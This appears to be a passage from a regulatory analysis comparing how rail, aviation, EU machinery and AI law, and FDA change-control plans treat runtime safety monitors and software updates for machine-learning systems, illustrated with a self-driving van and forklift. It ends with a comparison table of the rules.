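The threshold also covers only the accidents that the overlay is meant to prevent. A van company could therefore pass easily by defining the monitor's job narrowly. In the earlier update example, the monitor would score 99% if the company claimed only that it prevents crashes with stopped vehicles, even though it prevented only half of the crashes involving pedestrians. Railway law avoids this problem by listing the accidents that every PTC system must prevent, and a similar rule for cars would need its own list.

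A railway that modifies a safety-critical element must first revise its safety plan and apply to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). The application describes the change, its effect on safety and how the railway will treat any new hazards. A qualified representative must also state that the modified system is at least as safe as the old one. The FRA decides within 45 days, though it can let urgent changes go ahead sooner. If a van company had to wait 45 days for a decision on each update before submitting the next, it could release about eight updates a year.

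The safety plan must also deal with wrong data from other systems, such as errors in the track survey or in the data used to calculate braking. An overlay that is separate from the signalling can still depend on someone else's database. Similar errors made Stolz and colleagues' simulated vehicle hit obstacles when its shield had the wrong mass and brake settings.

The US rail rule is the clearest legal support for add-on monitors, but it suits a monitored function that changes slowly. Retraining can abruptly change how a neural network behaves, whereas a railway's drivers and signals don't all change at once. A version of the rule for cars would have to ban any loss of safety from AI updates as well as from changes to the monitor.

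### Aircraft and learned components

In civil aviation, engineers repeat the safety analyses whenever they change a system, as Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Under European rules, a change to an approved aircraft design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major otherwise. A company can make a major change to another manufacturer's design, such as adding equipment, under a supplemental type certificate. Adding a monitor that can command the flight controls would almost certainly be a major change, while adding one that only records data might be minor.

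ASTM F3269-21 already describes how to put a verified monitor around an unverified function. Deciding what regulators should accept from a learned function itself is harder. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on this, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them in a team, so it would not cover an aircraft that flies itself without human oversight. EASA planned a second proposal to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

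The proposal builds on guidance that EASA issued in 2024, which favours designing monitors in early. Under that guidance, an applicant should make the system able to check whether its inputs lie within the conditions it was designed for and whether its outputs stay within performance and confidence limits, and to record the results. These checks need access to the AI's data and known boundaries for its training, so they would be hard to add to a closed product.

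The same guidance also lets the applicant add a separate layer of protection, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup, if the evidence about the learned component leaves too much risk. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) applies both approaches to an aircraft that follows the runway's centre line by camera, using statistical analysis to help meet EASA's objectives and a runtime monitor to reduce the remaining risk.

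Having the required monitors doesn't guarantee that they work well. In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, the monitor that compared images with the training data was barely better than chance at catching the network's errors. A useful rule would require measured coverage and false alarm rates as well as the monitor itself.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It is meant to work with aviation's existing system-design process, in which engineers decide whether a monitor or backup can reduce the rigour required of another part. They have to settle the architecture before they know how strictly to develop the machine-learning part. A monitor added later could still help, but the team would have to return to the system-level analysis before it could reduce the rigour required elsewhere.

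Goodloe points out that a runtime monitor needs a precise property to check, a limit that no process standard removes. A monitor can check that an aircraft stays inside a permitted area, but not that a classifier has correctly recognised a bluebird, because nobody has written down exactly what a bluebird looks like. Goodloe suggests that designers can sometimes state a precise rule for the larger system even when they have none for the learned part. A rule about the van's stopping distance is one example.

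### When a change makes someone a manufacturer

European product law mostly deals with who is responsible after a product is changed. The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It would cover a self-driving forklift in the company's depot, but not the delivery van, which needs vehicle approval instead.

A later change to the forklift, whether physical or digital, is a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

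1. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
3. It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes a substantial change professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including a new conformity assessment. Suppose the depot adds a lidar monitor that can stop the forklift. If the monitor only reduces risk, the change is not substantial. But if a sudden stop, even one caused by a false alarm, could tip the forklift over when it is carrying a raised pallet, the monitor has created a new hazard. The depot may then need extra measures to keep the machine stable, and the change could count as substantial. The forklift's original manufacturer could avoid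 this by planning for such a monitor and assessing it in advance.

The regulation also requires a third-party assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Machines with such systems built in need the assessment too, but only for those systems. This favours a conventional monitor. If a neural network drives the forklift, simple lidar code that provides the safety function doesn't fall into this category, but a learned pedestrian detector in the same role may. It is unclear whether a network that stops learning before the sale still counts as "self-evolving".

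Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning in service, changes that the provider has specified in advance and documented are not substantial modifications. In the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a regulated product is high-risk if the product law requires a third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself.

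Cars and aircraft are on a separate list in the Act. Most of its requirements apply to them only through later rules for those industries, which is one reason for EASA's proposal.

Deadlines in older summaries of the Act may be out of date. The requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products were originally due to apply from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028 at the latest. Lawmakers also debated how far the Act should apply to machinery that already has its own regulation. The forklift's manufacturer would therefore need to check the current text to know which duties apply and when.

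### Medical changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in letting manufacturers agree on changes before they make them. Its guidance on AI in medical devices, which it completed in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, describes a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and it has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
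2. A protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes affect each other.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without another submission, as long as it follows the protocol. The manufacturer can't use the plan to release a retrained version that fails the agreed tests, or to make a change that the plan doesn't describe. A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

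The guidance treats new sensors according to what they measure. It gives accepting a new source of the same type of signal as an example of a change that may suit a plan. If a device predicts heart problems from an electrocardiogram, its manufacturer could plan to support another company's electrodes and specify how to test them. Adding a blood-oxygen sensor would introduce a different type of signal, which falls outside that example and is more likely to need its own review.

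For the van, replacing one camera with a similar model would resemble the new electrodes, while adding the radar would resemble the blood-oxygen sensor. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because the radar introduces new faults and requires new training data. But even a similar camera could handle glare differently and cause the AI to make new mistakes at sunset, so the tests in the plan would have to include those conditions and the monitor.

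This kind of plan would suit frequent updates to a van's AI better than a new approval each time. The company could commit in advance to testing every new version with its monitor and withholding any with a higher accident rate. Most of that testing would have to happen in simulation.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Does it favour separation or early design? | What does a late change trigger? |
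|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Separation, if each part can meet the requirement alone. Neutral on timing | An impact analysis, then repeat work on whatever the change affects |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Early design, with no fixed architecture | A fresh look at the AI's safety evidence, in proportion to the change |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (due in force January 2027) | Neither | A check on whether the change affects the approval. Thresholds for updates are still under discussion |
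| US positive train control rule | Separation, with a shorter risk assessment for overlays built to fail-safe principles | For safety-critical changes, a revised safety plan and an FRA decision within 45 days |
| EASA's AI proposal and guidance | Mainly early design, with a separate backup where risk remains | A new safety analysis, and approval as a major change if it appreciably affects airworthiness |
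| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Early decisions about architecture, which may include a separate monitor | A return to the system-level safety analysis |
| EU Machinery Regulation (from 20 January 2027) | Early planning, and conventional rather than learned safety functions | A new conformity assessment if the modification is substantial |
| EU AI Act | Early planning. Neutral on separation | A new assessment if a high-risk system changes substantially in a way the provider did not plan |
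| FDA change plans | Early planning. Neutral on separation | The agreed tests if the plan covers the change. Otherwise a new submission if the change is significant |
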